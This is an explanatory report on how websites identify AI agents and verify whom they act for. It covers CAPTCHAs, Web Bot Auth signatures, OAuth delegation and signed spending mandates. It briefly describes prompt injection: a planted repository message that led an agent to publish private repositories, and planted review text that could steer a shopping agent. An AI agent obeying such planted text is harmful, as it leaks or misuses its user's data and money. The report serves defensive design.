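A CAPTCHA can still make bulk abuse more expensive. At half a cent to two cents each, passing a million CAPTCHAs costs $5,000 to $20,000. That is a lot for someone who posts spam or tries stolen passwords, because nearly every attempt earns nothing. The price of a single pass doesn't deter an agent buying one pair of shoes or a person who needs one account. A CAPTCHA stops that agent only if the agent fails the puzzle or declines to attempt it.

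A CAPTCHA no longer shows that a person is present. Suppose half the visitors who see a puzzle are people and half are agents, and they pass at the rates in *CaptchaArena*, 94.1% for people and 69.2% for agents. Among those who pass on the first try, 58% are people. With three independent tries, almost all the people and 97% of the agents pass, and the share of people falls to 51%, barely above the 50% before the test. Even when a person solves the puzzle, that person may be a paid worker in another country who never sees the site.

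Harder puzzles improve these odds for a while. With the moving dots, 86% of first-try passes in the same example would come from people. A site could switch to such puzzles and replace them as models improve, and Liu and colleagues designed their system to generate new ones automatically. But each replacement still has to be easy for everyone who has a right to use the site, and CAPTCHAs have always done worst on this requirement.

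### What CAPTCHAs cost people

In the earlier example of a site with a million requests, the detector wrongly flagged 19,000. If each of those led to an image grid that took 20 seconds, which is within the range Searles and colleagues measured, people would lose about 105 hours. At 81% accuracy, people would fail the first puzzle about 3,600 times and have to do another. Liu and colleagues' new puzzles took people 31 seconds on average. Because detectors tend to flag the same people repeatedly, much of the lost time would fall on a small group.

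CAPTCHAs can prevent disabled people from using a site. A blind person can't select the squares with traffic lights. Sites often offer an audio version, but that requires good hearing, so a person who is both deaf and blind can use neither. A site can't just offer an easy alternative, because attackers will choose that version if machines can solve it.

The methods that now work best against agents make CAPTCHAs even less accessible to disabled people. Dragging a piece into an exact position requires a steady hand. Any text description that helped a blind visitor solve a moving-dot picture would also give away the answer. A check on pointer movement can reject people who navigate by keyboard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled users disproportionately and call for alternative formats, but all 27 of their CAPTCHA types are visual, so their 98.8% human score doesn't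 measure how people who can't see the puzzles would do.

Some people may use an agent because they find ordinary web pages hard to use. A CAPTCHA that stops the agent also shuts out the user. Anonymous tokens, which let a trusted party vouch for a visitor, are one attempt to replace the puzzle.

### Testing for an agent instead

Some online services now want agents as visitors and offer pages or interfaces designed for AI models. Their problem is simple scripts that can send thousands of junk requests at almost no cost. Xu and Li propose a CAPTCHA in reverse, which they call proof of agentness. They define it as a way to verify that a language model takes part in an interaction, meaning that its output helps to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. The reasoning is again economic, because each visitor must use a little computing to run a model, much as a CAPTCHA requires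 a little human attention.

Their test is a reading exercise. The service inserts random facts, such as names and quantities, into a prepared text of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then asks a question whose answer follows from those facts. The visitor has to work out the answer from the text, but the service chose the facts, so it can compute the answer without a model of its own. Setting and checking a question took its server about a third of a millisecond.

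Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models and two scripts that relied on keywords and fixed patterns. The models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly overall, and the weakest scored 85%. The scripts scored 21% and 4%. The models typically answered within a few seconds and used 1,647 tokens (words or parts of words) per question on average.

Retries matter here too, because a script that passes 21% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. Xu and Li suggest discarding questions that simple programs can answer. They also suggest keeping the texts secret and changing them regularly, since an attacker who collected enough of them could write a script to fit. They have not shown how the test would hold up against a script written to pass it. A patient person could also pass by reading the text, so the test separates models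 from simple programs but not from people.

A larger loophole is that a script can call a model to pass the test and then do everything else without one. If one pass allows a thousand requests, the cost per request is negligible. Frequent tests would close the loophole, but they would also slow honest agents down and make them use more tokens. The test also doesn't identify the agent's operator, user or purpose, and an attacker's agent can pass it as easily as a customer's.

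## How can an agent prove which service it belongs to?

Xu and Li's reading test shows that a language model took part in a visit, but not whose model it was. Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's operator instead, without showing whether a language model was involved. The operator signs its agent's requests with a private key, and the site traces them to a web address that the operator controls. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) defines the current version. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which checks such signatures, and Major works for Google, which sends some signed requests. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft in September 2026.

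### From the key to the decision

The operator lists its public key in a file called a key directory. The file has the same path on every operator's domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so a site that knows the domain can find the key without prior arrangement. OpenAI's directory, for example, is on chatgpt.com. The operator must serve the file over an encrypted connection, which assures the site that the file came from that domain.

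Before the agent's browser sends a request, the operator's software signs chosen parts of it and attaches the signature and the address of the directory. The site, or more often its CDN, fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory and uses it for the operator's later requests until the copy goes out of date.

Fetching carries a risk because the sender chooses the address. An attacker could give the address of an enormous file, or of a machine inside the site's private network, and the site's server would request it. Meunier and Major therefore advise checkers to limit file size and waiting time and to refuse private addresses.

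The check has three possible outcomes. A request is verified if the signature matches, and invalid if the signature doesn't match or has expired. It is unverified if the checker couldn't get the key, perhaps because the operator's server was down. Meunier and Major advise sites to handle unverified requests with their usual bot detection, since an outage isn't evidence about the sender.

The site then applies its own policy. It might let verified agents read product pages, limit how many requests each operator can send per minute, or block an operator.

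### A signed request, field by field

Suppose the agent shopping for running shoes opens a product page. Its request might look like this, with the long lines wrapped:

```
GET /shoes/trail-runner HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/143.0.0.0
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
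    created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
    keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNFx5Bj6au3YgAMQL/RzmUlZE8QZLIaXGRpw985
    hWnwPfMxT228NMk6ehRS1PSl4e8PhbNZACSanGdhEwYCCg==:
```

The shop and the operator are invented. The key ID and the signature are test values from the draft, so this signature would fail a real check. The first three lines are what any browser sends, and Web Bot Auth adds the rest:

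- `Signature-Agent` gives the address where the operator publishes its keys. The label `sig1` links this address to the signature with the same label, because a request can carry several signatures.
- `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, followed by some details about the signature. Here it covers the method (`GET`, which asks for a page), the authority (the shop's domain), the path (the page) and the `Signature-Agent` address.
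- `created` and `expires` give the start and end of the signature's validity in seconds since the beginning of 1970. This one is valid for one minute from noon UTC on December 1, 2026.
- `keyid` identifies the key that the site should use. It is a code computed from the public key itself, so the operator can't choose it freely.
- `tag` gives the signature's purpose. A site can ignore signatures that software made for other purposes.
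- `Signature` is the signature itself, written as text.

Signers may add `alg`, which names the signing algorithm, and `nonce`, a random value for one-time use. The draft requires the signature to cover at least the domain (or the full address of the page) and the `Signature-Agent` entry, but not the HTTP method or the path.

To make the signature, the operator's software writes the covered parts into a short text and signs that:

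```
"@method": GET
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /shoes/trail-runner
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796126400; ...
```

The last line repeats everything in `Signature-Input`, so nobody can postpone the expiry time without invalidating the signature. The site rebuilds this text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If someone changed the path in transit, the rebuilt text differs from the signed text and the check fails. The `User-Agent` line is not in the text, so anyone handling the request could change it undetected.

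### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that URL signed the covered parts of the request, but not who runs the agent. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there, so a criminal's requests can pass the check as easily as OpenAI's. A signature also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that the user agreed to what it is doing. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed protocol for consent and payment between sites and agents, notes that Web Bot Auth has no format for a user's permission. Xu and Li add that a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity, so a signature doesn't show that a model is involved.

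The signature may also belong to a different company from the one the site cares about. Many developers run their agents in browsers rented from a platform, and the platform signs the requests. Rijo reports that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, signs all its browser traffic with one key, and that Amazon plans to give customers separate keys. Until then, a site that has trouble with one customer's agent can't use the signature to tell it from other customers' agents.

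The draft lets both the agent and the rented browser sign a request. The browser's signature can cover the agent's. This shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it. *Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare's instructions for operators, describes another experiment, in which intermediaries that Cloudflare trusts pass along the name of the operator behind a request.

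### Why the site needs both the URL and the key

Under the draft, the URL of the key directory is the operator's identifier, because keys change. To replace a key, an operator adds the new one to its directory, lets both work for a while and then removes the old one. The URL stays the same, so the shop's rules for that operator continue to apply. If the shop had filed them under the key's ID, it would not recognize the agent after each change.

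The site must still look up the URL and the key as a pair. Suppose an attacker publishes her own key at mallory.example and sends the shop a correctly signed request, so that the shop stores her key. She then signs a second request with the same key but gives agent.example as the `Signature-Agent`. If the shop searches its stored keys by key ID alone, it finds her key, verifies the signature and credits the request to agent.example. The operator of agent.example can't notice or stop this, because the shop never fetches its directory. If the shop searches for the pair instead, it finds no such key stored for agent.example, fetches that operator's directory and refuses the attribution because the key isn't there.

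An attacker can also copy someone else's public key into her own directory. Jonathan Hoyland raised this risk at a working-group meeting in November 2025, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). She can't sign anything with the key, and she can't put her own address on the owner's requests, because the signature covers the address. But she could try to register the copied directory with a CDN as her own. To prevent this, Cloudflare requires the directory's server to sign its response with each listed key. Meunier and Major recommend such signatures but don't require them.

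An operator can abandon a URL with a bad reputation and start again at a new one. Web Bot Auth therefore helps a site admit operators that want to be recognised, but blocking a URL won't keep out an operator that wants to avoid recognition.

### Captured signatures and stolen keys

Anyone who has a copy of a signature can use it until it expires. Someone who finds one in a server's logs, or runs a proxy it passes through, can send it again without the private key, which is called a replay. If the signature covers only the shop's domain, the attacker can attach it to a request for any page or action on that domain. The signature in the example also covers the method and the path, so a copy would only open the same product page until the minute was up. It would not work at another shop, because every signature covers the domain.

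Operators therefore have reason to keep signatures short-lived. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A site can also require a nonce and refuse any it has seen before, but it then has to store them. Cloudflare encourages operators to include a nonce but doesn't check for repeats.

In August 2025, Castle, a security company, captured a request from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI chose to sign the domain, method, path and directory address, and made the signature valid for an hour. The request was a POST, the kind browsers use to submit forms, but the signature didn't cover the submitted data. Castle overstated the protection when it described such signatures as tied to the request's content. Anyone who copied the request could have sent different data to the same page under OpenAI's signature until the hour ended, unless the site refused repeated nonces.

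Meunier and Major leave submitted data out of the signature by default because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and signing the data would force software to hold it back until it was complete. That is reasonable for crawlers, but a shopping agent's submitted data includes the order and the delivery address, which most need protection. The agent can protect them by adding a digest, a short code computed from the data, and signing that too. Cloudflare warns operators to do this only if nothing can alter the data on the way.

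A stolen private key is worse than a captured signature, because the thief can sign new requests. The operator can only remove the key from its directory, and the protocol gives it no way to warn sites that it has done so. Each site continues to accept the key until its copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day. If the operator removed a stolen key at noon, a CDN that had fetched the directory at 11:59 could accept the thief's requests until 11:59 the next morning.

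Shorter-lived copies would reduce this delay but require more fetches. A site must also keep its stored keys when a fetch fails, because otherwise one broken server would cut the operator off from every site. A thief who could knock the directory offline might therefore keep a stolen key working for longer.

### Comparison with older methods

Web Bot Auth improves on three older ways for a bot to show where it comes from.

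| Method | Can an outsider fake it? | What the operator must do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Yes, by copying the text | Choose a name | Many agents give Chrome's name so that pages display properly |
| Published IP ranges | Hard, except for others who share the addresses | Keep a public list up to date | Cloud providers share and reassign addresses |
| Shared secret | Only with a stolen secret | Make an arrangement with every site | Both sides must change the secret together |
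| Web Bot Auth | Only with a stolen key or a captured signature | Publish keys and sign requests | Removing a key takes effect slowly |

An operator can make its IP addresses more reliable by buying its own block, but that is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from earlier owners. A shared secret works for a few partners but not for an agent that might visit any site on the web. It also weakens accountability, because the site has the same secret as the operator and could forge the operator's requests. Public keys avoid this problem because the site can use the operator's public key to check signatures but not to create them.

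In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed mutual TLS alongside signatures. With mutual TLS, the agent presents a digital certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, so it doesn't have to sign each request. But if a site asks an ordinary visitor for a certificate, the visitor gets a confusing error that they can't skip. To avoid this, Cloudflare suggested a flag that agents would use to announce that they had a certificate. It still favoured signatures because they rest on a finished standard and don't require sites to change their connection software. At the November 2025 meeting, Brian Campbell still argued for mutual TLS as the less burdensome approach.

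### From proposal to draft standard

Companies began using Web Bot Auth before the IETF had agreed to work on it. When Cloudflare published its proposal on May 15, 2025, OpenAI was already signing requests from its agent, then called Operator. Cloudflare began accepting signatures as proof of a bot's identity on July 1.

Later that month, supporters met in Madrid to discuss a working group. A Google engineer's slides for the meeting, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), gave a reason to include agents as well as crawlers: fraud systems had learned to treat automation as a sign of abuse, so agents were "guilty by association" and would need special treatment to succeed. The IETF approved the group's charter in October. Its announcement, *WG Action*, listed protection against impersonation as one purpose and also allowed for sites that want to offer automated visitors a different level of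 service.

Before the group adopted the proposal, Campbell, Eric Rescorla and Martin Thomson objected to the documents in November 2025 and asked for a clearer account of the problem and the use cases. The group's July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) gave 40 minutes to signatures and 40 to Rescorla's proposal for authenticating bots anonymously. The group adopted the signature draft on September 1, according to the version history on the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) page. No newer version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft is not yet a finished standard and expires on March 5, 2027, unless the group replaces it.

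Changes between versions of the draft already cause trouble. Signers used to send the `Signature-Agent` address without a label, but the current draft requires one. Cloudflare's instructions, last updated on August 27, allow only the old form and list the labelled one as an error. By those instructions, Cloudflare would reject the example request above even if its signature were correct. It would also reject Google's signed requests, which carry a label, unless it makes an exception for them or has since updated its software.

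### Who signs and who checks

In early 2026, request signing was rare even among well-known agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges, while six used Chrome-like strings and home or local connections, so they looked like human visitors.

Several other companies sign at least some requests:

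- Google has been testing signatures since the spring of 2026 on a subset of requests from Google-Agent, the name it uses for agents on its own servers. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to go on checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well.
- Amazon signs the requests of browsers on Bedrock AgentCore, as described above.
- Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers, and the agent Manus also sign, according to Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth*.
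- Meta has signed some requests since October, from its search crawler Meta-WebIndexer as well as from Muse.

The evidence on Meta comes from Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who noticed the signatures in his company's traffic. Rijo reports that the first ones may have appeared under the name Meta-ExternalTest, a name missing from Meta's public list of crawlers. At the end of October, the page with that list still described only IP address checks. Segura called the signatures a test, but Meta has not said what they are.

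Cloudflare and Akamai check signatures on their own servers before requests reach the sites behind them, and Fingerprint lists Amazon's cloud division among the companies that support this. A site can also check signatures itself, as the prototype in *terms.txt* does, along with three other tasks, in about 550 lines of code.

In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category called signed agents. An agent qualifies if an end user generally directs it, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy (Lee, *The age of agents*). The first members were ChatGPT Agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the browser platforms Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare planned to let its large customers set one rule for the whole category.

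Proving which service it belongs to doesn't guarantee an agent access. Cloudflare's own remote-browser service signs its requests and always gets the bot score that marks a visitor as automated. A site that blocks everything with that score would block the service unless it made an exception for signed agents. An agent that signs its requests gives up the chance to pass as a person and depends on sites to grant it access in return.

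Cloudflare also requires operators to register their key directories before it treats their requests as verified. Meunier and Major designed the protocol to work between parties that have never dealt with each other, but a new operator still needs Cloudflare's approval to be recognised on sites that rely on Cloudflare. This approval requirement is one reason for the objection that signing could close the web.

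### How much agent traffic is signed

Nobody seems to have published what share of agent traffic is signed. Google gives no figure for its signed subset, and Segura described the number of signed Meta requests only as "relatively small". Arkose Labs found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions disclosed no verified identity, so at most 2.3% could have been signed, but that finding predates Meta's test.

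HUMAN Security's October figures also suggest that most agent requests are unsigned, since Meta's Muse made 59% of the total. Even if OpenAI and the smaller operators had signed all their requests, the signed share would have been only 41% plus whatever Meta signed. While Muse is this dominant, the overall share depends mainly on how quickly Meta extends its test.

### Registries and agent cards

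A site can use a signature to find a key, but the key doesn't show what the agent is for or whom to contact about a problem. Sites can look this up by hand for a few well-known crawlers, but not for the thousands or millions of agents that Cloudflare's engineers expect, according to PPC Land. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes two formats to automate the search.

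A signature-agent card is a machine-readable file in which an operator describes its agent. It can include a name, a contact address, the location of the keys, the expected requests per second and the crawler rules that the agent follows. The `trigger` field is set to "fetcher" if a user starts the requests and "crawler" if the program scans on its own. The shoe-buying agent's card would have "fetcher", so a site could treat the agent differently from a program that collects pages for training.

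A registry is a plain list of these cards' addresses, one per line. Anyone can publish a registry. For example, a trade association could list agents it has reviewed, and shops could load that list instead of investigating each agent themselves.

Operators write their own cards, and nearly every field is optional. A valid signature would show that a card came from the key holder, but not that its contents were true, so a registry is only as reliable as the checks its publisher makes. The formats are also unfinished. The June 2026 draft has an incomplete section on privacy and no settled way to express request rates, and it expires on December 28.

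### What an unsigned request means

A site learns almost nothing about a sender from an unsigned request, because neither people's browsers nor most agents sign. If 2,000 of a million visitors are agents, as in Packer's count, and 2.3% of those agents sign, there are 46 signed visitors. Agents then make up 0.195% of the other 999,954 visitors, compared with 0.2% of all visitors.

Widespread signing would not make unsigned visitors more suspicious as a group. If 90% of the agents signed, only 200 of the 998,200 unsigned visitors would be agents, or 0.02%. Meunier and Major therefore reject the idea that a missing signature is evidence of automation or evasion.

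A missing signature can be evidence that a visitor isn't the agent it claims to be. In May 2025, an OpenAI engineer told Cloudflare that the company signed all of Operator's requests. If OpenAI still does this for its current agent, a site has good reason to doubt an unsigned request that claims to come from that agent. An unsigned request that claims to come from Google-Agent may still be genuine, because Google doesn't sign all of that agent's requests.

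A site can also ask for a signature by refusing a request and returning an `Accept-Signature` header that lists what the visitor should sign. An agent that supports this can sign the request and try again, but a person's browser can't, so an online shop that required a signature from every visitor would turn away its human customers.

Local agents are the hardest case for signing. If an operator put the same private key in every copy of its program, anyone who installed the program could try to extract the key and sign as the operator. Giving each user a separate key would avoid this, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person lets sites track that person. The operator could instead keep the key on its own servers and have the program send each request there for signing, but the operator would then learn which sites the user visits. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public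 services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) expects some agents to arrive with signatures and others to work in the customer's own browser.

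## How can a website learn whom an agent acts for and what it may do?

A signature can identify the operator behind the shoe order, but not the customer or her $120 limit. Today the shop usually learns who the customer is because the agent logs in as her, but it never learns her limit.

### When the agent logs in as the user

A user can share her account with an agent by giving it her password. She may type the password into the agent's browser or keep it in a password manager that the agent can use. Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* describes such an integration with 1Password. A local agent may not need the password, because it can use a session in which she is already signed in.

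Either way, the agent gets all the permissions of her account, and the shop can't give it fewer. The shop also can't tell from its records whether she or the agent made a particular change. Cutting off only the agent is difficult. A hosted agent that has the password can log in again after the shop ends its session, and a local agent shares the customer's session. Locking the account stops the agent but also shuts the customer out.

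Companies run their own agents in much the same way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors between AI models and outside services, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and 8.5% used OAuth, the usual standard for limited access. It also describes a 2025 incident in which a message planted in a public code repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones. The agent could do so because its one token covered every repository its user could reach.

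Most shopping sites give customers no way to set limits on an agent, according to earlier work by Kim and Kim that they cite in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026). A customer can write "spend at most $120" in her instructions, but the limit then holds only if the agent follows it. South, Marro and colleagues argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) that a site should be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted what it is trying to do.

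### Delegation through OAuth

When a person lets a scheduling app read her online calendar, she normally does so through OAuth 2.0, which gives a program limited access to an account without the password. If the shop offered OAuth to shopping agents, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the user to the shop's authorization server, the system that handles logins and permissions. The request lists the permissions that the agent wants (the scope), such as placing orders but not reading past ones.
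2. The user logs in there herself, sees what the agent is asking for, and approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, the server issues a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token. This is a piece of data, usually signed, that can contain the user's account, the agent's name, the scope and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away.
4. The agent attaches the token to its requests. The shop checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the action.
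5. When the token expires, the software asks for another. If the user has revoked her permission in the meantime, the server refuses.

Revoking the permission cuts off the agent without affecting the user's own login, but it may not take effect immediately. A shop that checks only the token will accept it until it expires, so in this example the agent could keep acting for up to ten minutes. The shop could instead check every request with the authorization server, but this would slow the site.

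An ordinary OAuth token identifies the application that asked for access, but one application may run many agents. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) therefore proposes that the user consent to a named agent, which must prove its own identity before it gets a token. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, explains that such a token links the user who consented, the application that asked for access and the agent that will act. A shop could then suspend one customer's use of one agent without affecting other customers or agents.

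OAuth fits agents imperfectly. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, objects that it assumes a person is at a browser to give consent, while agents start on demand and in large numbers. Typical scopes are also too coarse for shopping, since permission to place orders includes permission to place expensive ones. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed conditions. OAuth tokens are also mostly for programs that call a site's programming interface, whereas an agent clicking through ordinary pages sends cookies. The shop would therefore have to give the agent its own session with restricted rights and check those rights on every page.

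### A test of restricted agent sessions

Kim and Kim built a website that can identify whom an agent acts for and what it may do. The user asks a separate authorization service to create a secret key for one of her agents and chooses a trust level. In their example, a low-trust agent gets a five-minute session and a high-trust agent gets two hours. The agent collects the key, combines it with a random number from the site's login page and submits the result. The site fetches the same key from the service, repeats the calculation and admits the agent if the results match. It then checks each request for data against the limits the user has set for that agent.

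Kim and Kim ran five trials for each condition and trust level, with an agent based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The site admitted every agent with the right key and none with a wrong key. A low-trust agent could read the user's email address but not her phone number. The authorization service refused every key request from an agent the user had not authorized, and every repeated request for the same key. The site ended each session on time.

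Fixed code enforces the limits whatever the model does, so five trials are enough to show that the rules work in normal use. Five trials would be weak evidence that an unpredictable system was reliable, because one that failed 45% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty. Kim and Kim's trials don't show whether an attacker could find a mistake in the code, and the paper leaves formal verification for later work.

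The delays probably came mostly from the model. Successful runs took 127 to 140 seconds on average, but refused ones took 99 seconds even though those agents never reached the website.

The site also has a simulated checkout, where a high-trust agent reads the user's address, phone number and card details and enters them. The tests did not include a spending limit. South and colleagues recommend a safer arrangement, in which the selling site stores the card and enforces the limit itself, so the agent never needs the card number.

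### Identifying the individual agent

After a bad order, a shop may want to know which agent placed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. Two sessions with the same product can behave differently because their users gave different instructions, or because an attacker took over one of them. Each ID would include a unique identifier and attributes such as the operator's name, safety certifications or past incidents. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find that plane's maintenance history.

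Such IDs would help when a platform signs every customer's traffic with the same key. But someone could alter an ID on its way to the site, forge one in an operator's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and signatures expose forgeries. To stop other agents from using a genuine ID, the operator must also tie each ID to what its agent sends.

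Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents handle money or contact people. They would include the user's identity in an ID only when the stakes are high, and they would have websites still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a lower limit on requests.

South and colleagues propose an extension of OAuth that combines agent IDs with delegation. The user issues a signed credential that covers the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and some information about the user. The properties matter because a site may otherwise treat an agent as more capable than it is. In one of their examples, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment that the agent can't process, and the agent suggests a diagnosis without it. If the portal had been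 told of this limitation, it could have asked a human to review the video.

### Keeping the agent's key out of reach

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) adapts passkeys to prevent this. A passkey is a login key that a person's phone or laptop typically keeps in secure hardware. The browser uses it only on the site it belongs to, and only after the person confirms, for instance with a fingerprint.

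An agent can't supply a fingerprint, so in this design the user signs a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do, with her ordinary passkey. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps a different key for each site in secure hardware and signs the agent's requests if the mandate allows them. It gets the site's address from the software that manages the agent's connections, never from the AI model. Even if a fake shop fools the model, the authenticator can't sign, because it has no key for the fake shop's address.

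A mandate can also list actions that need fresh approval. The authenticator then sends a description of the action to the user's phone, and her approval covers only that action.

The site checks each login in a fixed order. It confirms that the credential exists and that nobody has revoked it, that the request is meant for this site and answers a fresh challenge, and that the signature is valid. It also checks a counter that must rise with each use, since a failure to rise suggests that someone has cloned the key. Next it checks that the mandate matches the one on file, has not expired and permits the action. Finally it checks that the key's hardware is secure enough and that any required human approval is attached. If every check passes, the site issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

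Ganesan wrote the design for coding agents and has not yet built a full version. The design doesn't protect against an attacker with administrator rights on the user's machine or a user who knowingly approves a harmful action. It also wouldn't protect a user who approves every request on her phone without reading it.

### The shoe purchase as a mandate

Suppose the user tells her agent to buy one pair of running shoes from one shop, for at most $120, before Friday. Her mandate might contain the following:

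```
agent key:    7Qm4...
account:      customer 48213
shop:         https://shop.example
action:       buy
item:         running shoes, size EU 39
quantity:     1
maximum:      $120.00, including tax and delivery
valid until:  Friday, December 4, 2026, 00:00 UTC
signature:    made with the user's passkey
```

The format is invented, but Ganesan's mandates contain the same kinds of information. The shop would treat the agent's requests as follows, taking each one separately unless the table mentions an earlier order:

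| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday: one pair for $112, free delivery | Pass | It meets every condition |
| The same pair with $9.95 for delivery | Fail | The total is $121.95 |
| Two pairs at $55 each | Fail | The total is only $110, but the quantity is two |
| The $112 pair at another shop | Fail | The mandate names shop.example |
| The $112 pair on Friday morning | Fail | The mandate has expired |
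| A change to the account's saved address | Fail | The mandate covers only buying |
| The $112 order from an agent with a copied mandate | Fail | That agent can't sign with the right key |
| Wednesday: a $60 pair, after Tuesday's order went through | Fail, if the shop keeps count | The user allowed one pair |
| A $119 pair that the user would have disliked | Pass | The mandate has no condition on taste |

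Most of these checks need only the mandate, the request and a clock. To enforce the limit of one pair, the shop must also record that the agent has used the mandate. If two orders arrive at the same moment, the shop must mark the mandate as used before it checks the second order, or it will accept both. The limit would be harder to enforce if the mandate named several shops, because they would need a shared record, perhaps kept by the user's bank.

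Someone also has to translate the user's sentence into exact conditions. She didn't say whether the $120 included delivery or in which time zone Friday begins. Friday starts eight hours later in California than in UTC, so this mandate would expire there on Thursday afternoon. South and colleagues propose turning plain-language instructions into access rules that people can inspect. Under Ganesan's design, the user sees the draft mandate in plain language before she signs it, so she can catch such mistakes.

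The $119 pair passes even if the agent chose it because of text an attacker planted in a review. A mandate limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it can't prevent a bad choice within those limits. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), a draft written for the IETF, proposes including the user's original intent in the authorization, alongside the permitted actions. That might help settle a dispute afterwards, but the shop's software still couldn't determine whether she would like the shoes.

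### Passing permission to another agent

If the shopping agent uses a second agent to handle payment, the shop needs to trace the permission through both agents back to the user. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no adequate way to link several steps.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes that each agent pass on a chain of permissions in which every link may narrow the one before it but never widen it. The shopping agent could authorize the payment agent to spend $112 by Wednesday, but not $130 or anything on Saturday. The site checks every link, because if it checked only the last one, an agent in the middle could grant itself a larger allowance without anyone noticing.

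### Binding a payment to consent

According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*, merchants want to know whether an agent is approved, whether it represents a known customer and what that customer told it to do. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to check whether an agent is approved.

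In Visa's protocol, the agent can add signed information about the customer and her payment to its request, which helps the shop match her to an existing account. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a payment token, a substitute for the card number that the network can link to that agent and to the cardholder's consent. A thief who copied the token would not have the card number. Kim and Kim point out that Agent Pay works only within Mastercard's payment system.

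Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies on mandates that the user signs. If she is present at checkout, she signs the exact cart, including the items and the price. If she is away, the agent uses conditions that she signed earlier, much like the shoe mandate. The card network and the bank learn from a further mandate that an agent took part. A signed cart is much better evidence that she wanted a particular pair of shoes, but she has to stop and review it, which may be what she used an agent to avoid.

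An agent's wallet can also enforce spending limits. In August 2026, Cloudflare began taking reservations for a system that gives each agent its own wallet. ID Tech Wire's *Cloudflare introduces wallet handles for AI agent identity and payments* (2026) reports that the owner can set an allowance, a list of permitted merchants and a maximum transaction size, and that payments will follow later. Such a wallet could enforce the $120 limit across several shops without their cooperation. With only those three controls, though, it couldn't stop the agent from buying two pairs of shoes instead of one, or socks instead of shoes, within that limit.

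### Who bears a disputed charge

A mandate provides evidence about a disputed purchase, but consumer law and the card networks' rules determine who pays. If a thief uses a stolen card through an agent, the ordinary rules for online fraud are a reasonable guide. Under those rules, the loss usually falls on the shop, or on the card's issuer if the issuer authenticated the buyer during checkout.

Liability for an agent's mistake is harder to assign. US federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorized. A user who gives her agent the card and tells it to shop has arguably given it that authority, even if it buys the wrong item. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

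Signed limits would at least show where the mistake happened. If the shop accepted a $140 order when the mandate's limit was $120, the shop has the weakest case. If the user said $120 but the operator's software wrote $210 into the mandate, the operator seems to be at fault, although she did sign it. If the order meets every condition but she dislikes the shoes, her best remedy is the shop's returns policy. Without a mandate, the shop couldn't tell these cases apart.

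### Acting against one user of a shared agent

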